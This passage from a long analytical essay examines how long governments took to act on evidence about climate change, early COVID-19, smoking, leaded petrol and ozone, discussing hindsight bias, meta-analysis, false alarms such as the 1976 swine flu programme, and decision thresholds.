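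Barrett's theory doesn't easily explain why European governments accepted Kyoto's limits and mostly met them, though the collapse of East German industry and Britain's switch to gas made the limits easier to meet. In 2020 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that governments seldom make their climate policies depend on what other countries do. They thought the main conflict was within each country, between industries that would lose from such policies and those that would gain. American politics offers evidence for both views. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Oil, coal and car companies had lobbied hard against limits and publicised doubts about the science, as the cigarette makers had. They also had far more to lose than DuPont, for which CFCs were a small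 business. Fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy.

### Slow institutions or conflicting interests?

Slow procedures explain part of the delay before 1990. The Academy took four years to follow up the Charney report, including nearly a year waiting for funds. The IPCC's first report came seven years after *Changing Climate*. Faster work might have shortened the delay by several years but not eliminated it, because scientists were also uncertain about the harm.

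Slow science and procedure explain much less of the delay after 1990. Governments agreed on the climate convention within two years of the IPCC's first report, and many of them were strengthening the ozone treaty at the time, so they knew how to negotiate and enforce limits on a gas. The US constitution's requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty is an obstacle, but a lower threshold would not have helped a treaty that faced a 95 to 0 vote. If we attribute the years up to 1990 to science and procedure and the years since then to costs and conflicting interests, costs and conflicting interests account for about three-quarters of the 47 years. This division is crude, but any fair version of it seems unlikely to put most of the blame on slow institutions.

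The costs also depended on what governments had done earlier. The Reagan administration cut federal spending on solar research steeply in the early 1980s, and the large subsidies that made panels cheap came about twenty years later. If governments had paid for that work sooner, the choice they faced at Kyoto might have been less expensive, though nobody can say by how much.

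## What did a delay of weeks cost in early COVID-19?

The delays over lead, tobacco and climate change lasted years or decades. In early 2020, many governments responded much faster, ordering people to stay at home within eight weeks of the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring an emergency over COVID-19. But infections were doubling every few days, and by one well-known estimate, England could have roughly halved the deaths in its first wave by acting a week sooner.

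### What was known on which day

On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. A Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning, and the commission announced 27 cases that afternoon. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO's member states had requested, found that the news reached WHO by three routes on 31 December, including an email from Taiwan's disease control agency asking for more information. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, and on 11 January a Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome, which let scientists anywhere design a test. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China two days later.

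Nobody outside China could yet tell how easily the virus spread between people. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on television that it was spreading this way and had infected health workers. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, when China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths. The next day *The Lancet* published the first clinical series, which described 41 hospital patients. Thirteen had needed intensive care and six had died, though most of the 41 had no underlying illness. Hospital patients are sicker than other infected people, so these figures overstated the risk to the average infected person, but they showed that the disease was serious.

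WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an international emergency. It met again a week later, and WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. That makes 30 January a fairly cautious date for decisive evidence, and one could argue for about a week earlier.

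Most governments did little in the weeks that followed. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said governments held back because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how bad the disease would be. On 21 February doctors in northern Italy discovered an outbreak with no known link to China. By 9 March Italy had reported 463 deaths, and hospitals in one of the richest parts of Europe were running out of intensive care beds. WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March.

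### Five governments

| Place | Early measures | What the government had in hand | Order to stay at home | Days after 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Checks on passengers from Wuhan, 31 December | News of a cluster of pneumonia cases | None in 2020 | – |
| South Korea | Emergency approval of a test, 4 February | Fewer than 20 cases at home | None in 2020 | – |
| Italy | Flights from China stopped, 31 January; 11 towns closed, 23 February | First two imported cases; then a local outbreak of unknown origin | 10 March | 40 |
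| New York State | Limits on gatherings, 12 March | Local spread and two weeks of news from Italy | 22 March | 52 |
| UK | Advice to avoid contact with others, 16 March | Evidence that cases were several times higher than estimated | 23 March | 53 |

Taiwan acted on an early warning, three weeks before anyone confirmed that the virus spread easily. Its officials had no better evidence than other governments, but they remembered SARS, a related disease that had killed dozens of people there in 2003. They opened an emergency command centre on 20 January, the day before Taiwan's first case, and began rationing masks in early February. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. By early December, England had recorded 117 deaths per 100,000 people, and South Korea about one. Timing cannot explain the whole difference, because Taiwan and South Korea also traced contacts and enforced quarantine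 much more thoroughly than England did. Quick measures could also fail, as Italy's ban on flights did, because infected people could arrive by other routes.

Britain had more warning than Italy but did not know how far the virus had already spread. According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings in February, and official activity slowed during a school holiday. The BBC's Hugh Pym, summarising the public inquiry's report, writes that containment had failed by 12 March but that scientific advisers did not recommend abandoning it because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment. As with mad cow disease, the government lacked evidence partly because it collected too little.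 Britain had few tests and at first used them mainly on people who had travelled.

### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 one traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, to South Korea. It spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed at least 36. At first only the national disease agency could test for it. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that 17 local government laboratories joined on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. Cases were already falling while testing was still catching up with demand. MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when the first patients fell ill. *Infectious disease-related laws* reports that state auditors later criticised officials for starting their investigation late and ending it too soon.

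South Korea then changed its law so that officials could approve unlicensed test kits during an outbreak. Officials began working with biotechnology companies on a test in January 2020, soon after scientists published the genome of the new virus. *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* says they opened the emergency procedure late that month and had an authorised kit six days later, on 4 February. (*COVID-19 in South Korea*, by clinicians there, gives 7 February.) According to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, capacity passed 15,000 tests a day before the end of February and later exceeded 20,000, with 633 testing sites, including drive-through clinics. A large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in mid-February, but officials could test widely enough to find and isolate cases, and new infections were falling by early March without a national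 lockdown.

The United States had a similar legal power and used it to authorise a COVID-19 test on the same day, 4 February, but tested far fewer people. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes the difference to the origins of the two laws. Congress passed the American law after the 2001 anthrax letters, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to the public after an attack, while South Korea designed its law to allow mass testing. Kim's explanation fits what happened later, when the United States authorised vaccines quickly and South Korea was slow to do so. But faulty early kits also limited American testing, as did a rule that, until 29 February, required most hospital and university laboratories to get federal approval before using their own tests.

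South Korea's preparations were also incomplete. The clinicians point out that it had not built the specialised hospitals it had planned, and that its disease agency was still part of the health ministry. A legal shortcut and working relationships with companies that could make tests helped most, and both were fairly cheap.

### Estimates of what a week was worth

In May 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how many American deaths earlier action would have prevented. They used data on commuting and other travel to model how the virus moved between the country's 3,142 counties. They then fitted the model to reported cases and deaths to infer how fast the virus had spread in each county from day to day. Transmission had dropped sharply after 15 March as states closed schools and businesses. To estimate the effect of acting earlier, they reran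 the model with the same drop starting one or two weeks sooner.

They found that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 54 per cent of the deaths reported by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent, or about 58,000. In the New York area, where the virus had spread especially fast, acting one week earlier would have prevented 86 per cent.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) fitted a more detailed model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in seven regions of England. It put first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced them to 25,600, while locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. An earlier version of the model estimated that the earlier lockdown would have reduced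 deaths from 36,700 to 15,700, so the estimated share of deaths prevented fell from 57 to 47 per cent as the researchers revised their assumptions. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* used a simpler method for Italy, extending the trends in new cases before and after the lockdown.

| Country | Deaths counted up to | Deaths prevented by acting a week earlier | Share of deaths |
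|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 May 2020 | 35,300 (28,500–41,700) | 54% |
| England | 1 July 2020 | 23,000 (10,200–32,700) | 47% |
| Italy | 3 May 2020 | 12,800 | 44% |

The ranges in brackets cover uncertainty within each model. They leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

The English estimate became widely known in November 2025, when the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and says the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. It adds that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if governments had introduced milder restrictions sooner.

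The report's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the figure. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the director of Britain's statistics regulator, objected that the word concealed a great deal of uncertainty (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). He also pointed out that the summary had misdescribed the calculation. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that the calculation put both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. A lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it would presumably have saved fewer people. Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in his reply that the wording was "too definitive" but stood by the finding that the lockdown came too late (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

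### Would earlier orders have worked as well?

The main point of *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), a critique by the statisticians Wood and Wit, is that many people had changed their behaviour before governments ordered them to. Wood and Wit rebuilt the English model. An epidemic shrinks when *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, falls below 1. The original model let the trend in transmission change only at chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements. When Wood and Wit let it change at any time and corrected some assumptions about how the disease progresses, *R* fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started supported this result, suggesting that new infections peaked about nine days before the lockdown.

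Wood and Wit conclude that the model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people an earlier lockdown would have saved. They seem right that it cannot separate the effect of the legal order from that of everything else that happened in March, including an information campaign, advice to work from home and the closure of schools and pubs. But this does less to weaken the broader claim that a week mattered. If milder measures and public alarm were enough to make infections fall, the same changes a week sooner would also have saved many lives, possibly without a lockdown.

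People might not have responded in the same way a week sooner. On 9 March Britain had reported only a handful of deaths, and Italy announced its national lockdown that evening. Some of the caution people showed in the following fortnight came from watching both countries get worse, and an earlier order could not have produced that caution. Pei's team acknowledged that people might comply less when they see less danger. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, an appraisal of their study, adds that the study lumped all the measures together and that its results apply mainly to dense cities. All three estimates therefore probably overstate what an earlier order alone would have done.

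Studies that compare places find a weaker effect. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order made only a modest difference to when cases and deaths peaked, except in places that acted late. The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), called the 48 per cent reduction "simply not credible" and cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. But that average mainly reflects how much strict rules added to milder ones, so it is a poor guide to the effect of everybody changing their behaviour a week earlier.

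An earlier lockdown might also have postponed some deaths instead of preventing them. Knock and colleagues warn that it could have led to a larger second wave, which their count leaves out because it ends on 1 July. By their figures, about 1 per cent of infected people died at the start of the first wave, so 23,000 fewer deaths means roughly 2.3 million fewer infections, or 4 per cent of England's population. With that many more people lacking immunity, the virus would have spread somewhat faster in the autumn. But by the end of the first wave, the share of infected people who died had fallen to 0.79 per cent, partly because hospitals had learned to treat the disease better. At that rate, even if all 2.3 million had caught the virus later that year, nearly 5,000 fewer of them would have died than at the start of the first wave. Anyone who avoided infection until 2021 could also be vaccinated.

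### The case for waiting

In early January, a careful official had good reason to be unsure. China had reported a few dozen cases. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in the information China shared before 20 January and the punishment of people who spoke publicly about the outbreak. Health authorities had contained SARS in 2003 after about 8,000 cases, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than many had feared. Even when WHO declared an emergency, its committee recommended no restrictions on travel.

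Restrictions also did serious harm. Wood and Wit cite an estimate by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that disruption from containment measures in India led to about 150,000 extra child deaths and 60,000 extra stillbirths. India locked down early in its epidemic, in late March, with about 500 confirmed cases, and the government credited the lockdown with preventing about 80,000 deaths. Wood and Wit also argue that in Britain the economic damage might eventually take more years of life than the virus would have. They compare the 3 million years of life that an almost unchecked epidemic might have taken with at least 9 million lost after the financial crisis of 2008. This comparison is shaky because they attribute a widening gap in life expectancy between rich and poor to the crisis, and the gap may have had other causes.

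*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) compares the cost of Britain's response with what its health service normally pays for treatment, which is up to about £30,000 for each year of life added. If restrictions saved 300,000 people who would each have lived another ten years, that standard would justify spending £90 billion. The government spent several times as much on the pandemic, but some of that spending would have been necessary even without restrictions, because frightened customers would have stayed away from shops and restaurants.

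These costs are a strong argument against long lockdowns, but a weaker one against acting sooner, because early restrictions might have been milder or shorter. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it is sometimes better to delay a measure while learning more about a disease, but that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 leaves effectively no time for this. In February, governments could also have taken cheaper steps than lockdown, such as buying tests, recruiting contact tracers and checking hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia for the virus. If the outbreak had faded as SARS did, they would have wasted some money but kept most of the equipment.

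## Can we date decisive evidence without hindsight?

Once a hazard has proved real, early evidence of it looks stronger than it did at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. A historian dating the decisive evidence will therefore tend to choose too early a date and measure too long a delay. For example, knowing how the first wave of COVID-19 turned out makes it hard to judge what officials should have believed in January 2020.

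### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes, in this case a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told which outcome had occurred, but each was told a different one, so three of the groups were given a false answer.

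Fischhoff had students read a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate the chances of different outcomes. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who believed it had. Fischhoff tested 24 reported outcomes, and the average estimate rose every time, by 10.8 percentage points overall. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won found it important that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won did not.

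In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how uninformed students had answered, which is close to what a historian does. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Later studies have mostly found the same bias, but it is not very large. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who do not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, or about 0.35 on the same scale. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had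 mixed results. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated his second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists that study and one other as failed replications, and a study with 890 participants as a successful one.

Trying hard to be fair does not seem to reduce hindsight bias much. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies where researchers tried to reduce it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but suggests that helping them reconstruct what people thought at the time might help.

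Choosing which documents to show the reader creates a further difficulty for historians. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American codebreakers had read a message asking Japan's consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour, which now looks like an obvious warning. But Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the intelligence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia. Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Yandell Henderson's 1925 prediction that leaded petrol would poison people "insidiously" similarly stands out now because he was right, while few people remember the mistaken warnings of the 1920s.

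### Adding up the studies year by year

One way to limit hindsight is to calculate what the published evidence showed at each date. A cumulative meta-analysis does this by pooling all the studies of a question published up to a given year, then recalculating as each new study appears. It shows when a reader who had collected all the studies published so far could first have been fairly sure that the result was not due to chance.

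In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues did this for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled results showed that the drug cut the odds of death by about a quarter (odds ratio 0.74, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and hardly changed the estimate. It took two very large trials, reported in 1986 and 1988, to persuade most doctors. In those two trials, the drug prevented about 2.5 deaths per hundred patients. About half of the 34,542 later patients did not receive it, so by a rough calculation 400 of them died who would have lived with it. Many more patients outside the trials went without it.

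In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues applied the method to a hazard. From 1943 to 1988, some books for parents and doctors recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The studies available by 1970, taken together, showed that front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of sudden infant death compared with sleeping on the back. Britain began a national campaign against front sleeping 21 years later, in 1991, and deaths fell sharply. Gilbert's team estimated that a proper review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia.

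These dates are probably somewhat too early. The 1970 result for babies had a confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47, so the true effect could have been slight. Repeating the calculation also raises the risk of a false positive. Testing at the usual 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches of data carries about a 19 per cent risk of at least one. In 1991 a pooled analysis of seven small trials suggested that magnesium roughly halved deaths after a heart attack, but in 1995 a trial with 58,000 patients found no benefit. A historian who knew only about streptokinase would conclude that doctors should not have waited for large trials.

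The method also needs many similar studies of the same question. Researchers could repeatedly compare smokers with non-smokers, but they could not make that kind of comparison for ozone depletion because there is only one ozone layer.

### Measuring agreement from citations

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed another method in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They assumed that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, so a divided field should form separate clusters of papers that cite one another, and these should merge as agreement grows. *Modularity* measures how separate the clusters are as the share of citations that stay within clusters, minus the share expected by chance. Suppose a field has two equal camps and 90 per cent of citations stay within a camp. Chance would give 50 per cent, so modularity is 0.4. If the share within camps falls to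 60 per cent, modularity falls to 0.1.

The Conversation reports that, by this measure, by the early 1990s scientists had settled whether people were changing the climate and then moved on to narrower questions. This timing fits with the IPCC's first report, published in 1990. The debate on smoking and cancer, by contrast, rose and fell for decades before it settled. In research on vaccines and autism, scientists who already agreed kept answering critics from outside the field.

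Critics objected that the method does not distinguish approving citations from hostile ones. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that somebody would have to judge each citation, which would bring back the bias they wanted to avoid. This defence is reasonable, but the result for smoking exposes a more serious problem. Tobacco companies prolonged the argument by paying for publishable research, so the method partly measures how long they could keep it going. If we dated decisive evidence from the end of that argument, the companies' campaign would make the government's delay look shorter.

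### What experts recorded at the time

Hindsight can distort memories, but not forecasts and surveys made before the outcome was known. In 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. The students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

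A record from the tobacco industry itself helps date the evidence on smoking. In 1958, three scientists working for British cigarette companies visited laboratories and offices in the United States and Canada and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The scientists had good reason to look for doubters, so it is hard to argue that experts were still evenly divided then.

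Other records make officials look more reasonable. The US National Academy of Sciences considerably lowered its forecasts of ozone loss between the 1974 theory and the 1985 report of the ozone hole, which anyone who reads only those two papers will miss. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts for four predictions about COVID-19 by the end of the year. For each, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer. On average, only 1.8 of each expert's four ranges did, and the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic. Officials' doubts in January are easier to understand given that specialists were still too optimistic in April.

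However, expert opinion is a poor guide when one interested party controls the research. A 1960 survey of lead specialists would mainly have shown how many of them relied on Robert Kehoe's work.

### The five cases with two dates each

None of these methods gives one correct date for decisive evidence. It is more honest to give an early and a late date that a reasonable person could defend, and see which conclusions hold for both.

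| Hazard | Early date | Late date | First binding rule counted | Lag from early date | Lag from late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | 1965: Patterson's article on human exposure | 1979: Needleman's study of lead and children's IQ | Federal health-based limit, December 1973 | 8 years | Rule came 5 years before |
| Smoking, UK | 1950: first large case-control studies | 1959: Cornfield's reply to Fisher | Ban on television advertising, 1965 | 15 years | 6 years |
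| Ozone depletion | 1974: theory of Molina and Rowland | March 1988: Ozone Trends Panel | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 13 years | Treaty came 6 months before |
| Climate change | 1979: Charney report | 1990: first IPCC report | Kyoto Protocol adopted, 1997 | 18 years | 7 years |
| COVID-19, UK | 23 January 2020: Wuhan lockdown | 21 February 2020: outbreak in Italy | Order to stay at home, 23 March 2020 | 60 days | 31 days |

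Choosing the later date for decisive evidence roughly halves the lag for COVID-19 and cuts it by more than half for smoking and climate change. For ozone and leaded petrol, the choice of date determines whether governments acted before or after the evidence was decisive. People need the early dates to argue that institutions never act until they have proof, and the late dates to argue that they often act in time.

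Some conclusions hold whichever date we choose. Governments took at least six years to restrict cigarettes and at least seven to agree binding limits on greenhouse gases, which took effect in 2005. Stronger measures also came late by almost any count. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 31 years after the early date and 17 after the late one. The table leaves out 1925 for leaded petrol because Henderson's calculation was an early warning that could not be confirmed with the methods of the time. Counting from 1925 would give a lag of 48 years.

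### Choosing cases after the fact

Better dates cannot correct for the way historians choose their cases. All five of these hazards proved to be real, which is largely why people study them. Suppose scientists give 100 warnings and 20 turn out to be right. A history of those 20 will describe many ignored experts and avoidable deaths, but it cannot show how much harm or expense acting on the other 80 would have caused.

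Prompt responses are also easy to overlook. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, five of the 34 case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* describe precautionary action. In three others, regulators acted quickly once they had evidence of harm in just four to seven people. These cases involved DES (a drug given to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (used to make plastic) and the pesticide DBCP. So few victims were noticeable because they had very rare cancers or, with DBCP, low sperm counts, whereas a few extra lung cancers among smokers would not have stood out.

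To find out how often precaution is a mistake, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (a probability of at least 67 per cent) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified, the same four that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had identified in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

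| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms did fairly little damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease to ruin the harvest, but the disease did much less harm than it had the year before. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not have this effect in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years, though later reviews found irradiated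 food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution where it is warranted. The first conclusion depends heavily on which cases they excluded. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is 5 per cent, but 32 of the 88 had no verdict. Counting only the false alarms and the real risks gives 4 out of 32, or 13 per cent. If every alarm that led to no regulation was also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, since some of those alarms may have been justified. But leaving them all out hides the harm that a false alarm can do without leading to regulation. Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine despite the false claim that it caused autism, yet the claim led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children.

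The undecided cases cause a similar problem, because showing that something is safe is much harder than showing that it is dangerous. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A harmless chemical could therefore stay undecided for decades. Mobile phones were undecided when the review appeared, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer. Some other verdicts are debatable. The list includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

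Nearly a third of these supposed false alarms were real risks, including ozone depletion and global warming, even though most of the examples came from critics of regulation, who would be expected to pick false alarms. The review is therefore good evidence that critics often called warnings false alarms too soon, but it cannot show what share of all warnings are false.

A list made before the outcomes were known would be more informative. In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes published an article in *Science* about the limits of epidemiology, with many examples of supposed links he doubted. McCullough, Maliniak and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiology beyond its limits*, checked what public health bodies had since concluded about them. Of 41 links, 11 are now accepted as causal, 5 have been rejected and 25 are still undecided. The accepted links include the one between alcohol and breast cancer.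 One epidemiologist had told Taubes that only a single colleague believed in that link.

About two-thirds of the settled links were real, though Taubes had picked them as examples of weak science. That share probably overstates how often the warnings were right, because health bodies have more reason to announce that something causes cancer than that it does not. Most of the effects were modest. More strikingly, 61 per cent of the links were still unsettled after 25 years, so a government that waited for a firm answer would usually have had to wait longer than that.

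### Swine flu in 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains had often appeared at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next, and every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. Some also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977.

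In March the government's vaccine advisers favoured vaccinating the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, but some members reportedly talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because the 1957 pandemic had arrived early, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses.

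President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." Meanwhile, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. An American study in monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Officials knew of the British results but continued the programme.

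About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when reports came in of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government suspended the programme, and swine flu did not return anywhere that winter. Vaccination had cost more than $120 million, and over 4,100 lawsuits probably added close to $100 million.

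Newspapers accused officials of incompetence, but Hansen and Tickner think it is still not obvious that Ford was wrong to act. Hindsight can make a false alarm look foolish, as it can make an ignored warning look conclusive. The better criticism of the programme is that officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Storing the vaccine would have carried a real risk of acting too late, but the British results strengthened the case for waiting before injecting tens of millions of people.

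### How much proof is enough?

Ford did not need to think a pandemic likely in order to justify preparing for one. Let *C* be the cost of acting if the hazard is not real, and *L* the net loss from failing to act if it is. Acting is the better choice on average when the probability *p* that the hazard is real satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, and Congress was asked for $135 million for the vaccine. If vaccination would have prevented an equal loss, *L* was $7 billion minus the $135 million, and the programme was worth its cost at any probability above about 2 per cent. If it would have prevented half that loss, the threshold was about 4 per cent. The $7 billion includes the economic cost of about 70,000 deaths, but the calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects and the lawsuits.

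The threshold depends on the response as well as the hazard. Laying a baby on its back is almost no burden, so parents should have had that advice long before the evidence was decisive. Banning cigarettes would have placed a large burden on millions of people who wanted to smoke, but printing a warning on the packet would not. Austin Bradford Hill made much the same point in 1965 when he asked for stronger evidence before more burdensome measures. A good substitute also lowers the threshold, because people lose less if the response proves mistaken. Hansen and Tickner point out that consumers lost little from the delay in food irradiation because better hygiene could also make food safer.

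This calculation is only as reliable as its estimates. In 1979 nobody could reliably estimate the damage from climate change, and a small chance of an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any expense. The calculation also assumes that the choice is to act now or never. If better evidence will arrive soon and the harm is not imminent, a costly measure that is hard to reverse may be worth postponing even when *p* is above the threshold.

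People also disagree about the threshold because a mistake would harm them in different ways. The makers of leaded petrol would have paid much of the cost of a mistaken ban, while the public would breathe the lead if regulators mistakenly allowed it. Kehoe's demand that critics first show "an actual hazard" set the threshold close to certainty, which suited Ethyl's shareholders but put children living beside busy roads at risk.

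## How long is a delay when the hazard is growing?

A delay counted in days or years does not show how much the hazard grew while institutions waited. For that, it helps to count in doublings. If a quantity doubles every *T*, then during a lag of *L* it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

Measured in doublings of the hazard, a two-week delay in responding to COVID-19 in early 2020 was longer than the 47 years since the Charney report of 1979 on CO₂ and climate. Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues later estimated that confirmed COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled about every three days before restrictions took hold. At that rate, the epidemic would have doubled about 4.7 times in two weeks, growing about 25-fold. World emissions of fossil CO₂ have doubled only about once since the Charney report.

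The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, *T*. Most early studies of COVID-19 put it at five to seven days. An official who believed it was six days would have expected the epidemic to grow fivefold during a two-week delay.

The other cases fit on the same scale only roughly, because the figures measure different things.

| Hazard | Period | What grew | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
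| COVID-19, UK | 21 February to 23 March 2020 | Infections | Up to 1,300-fold | 10 |
| Climate change | 1979 to 2026 | Yearly fossil CO₂ emissions | 2.0-fold | 1.0 |
| Ozone depletion | Early 1970s to late 1980s | Chlorine in the stratosphere | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1965 to 1973 | Petrol sold, nearly all of it leaded | 1.45-fold | 0.5 |
| Smoking, US | 1950 to early 1960s | Cigarettes sold | 1.35-fold | 0.4 |

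The COVID-19 figure assumes that infections doubled every three days until the lockdown, so it is an upper limit. But even half as many doublings would exceed the total for the other four rows. Governments acted far sooner in 2020 than they had on tobacco or lead, but the hazard doubled more times before they acted.

### What the count leaves out

A count of doublings measures how much a problem has grown by the time somebody responds, but not how much harm it has done. Cigarette sales grew by less than half a doubling, yet smoking went on to kill tens of millions of people.

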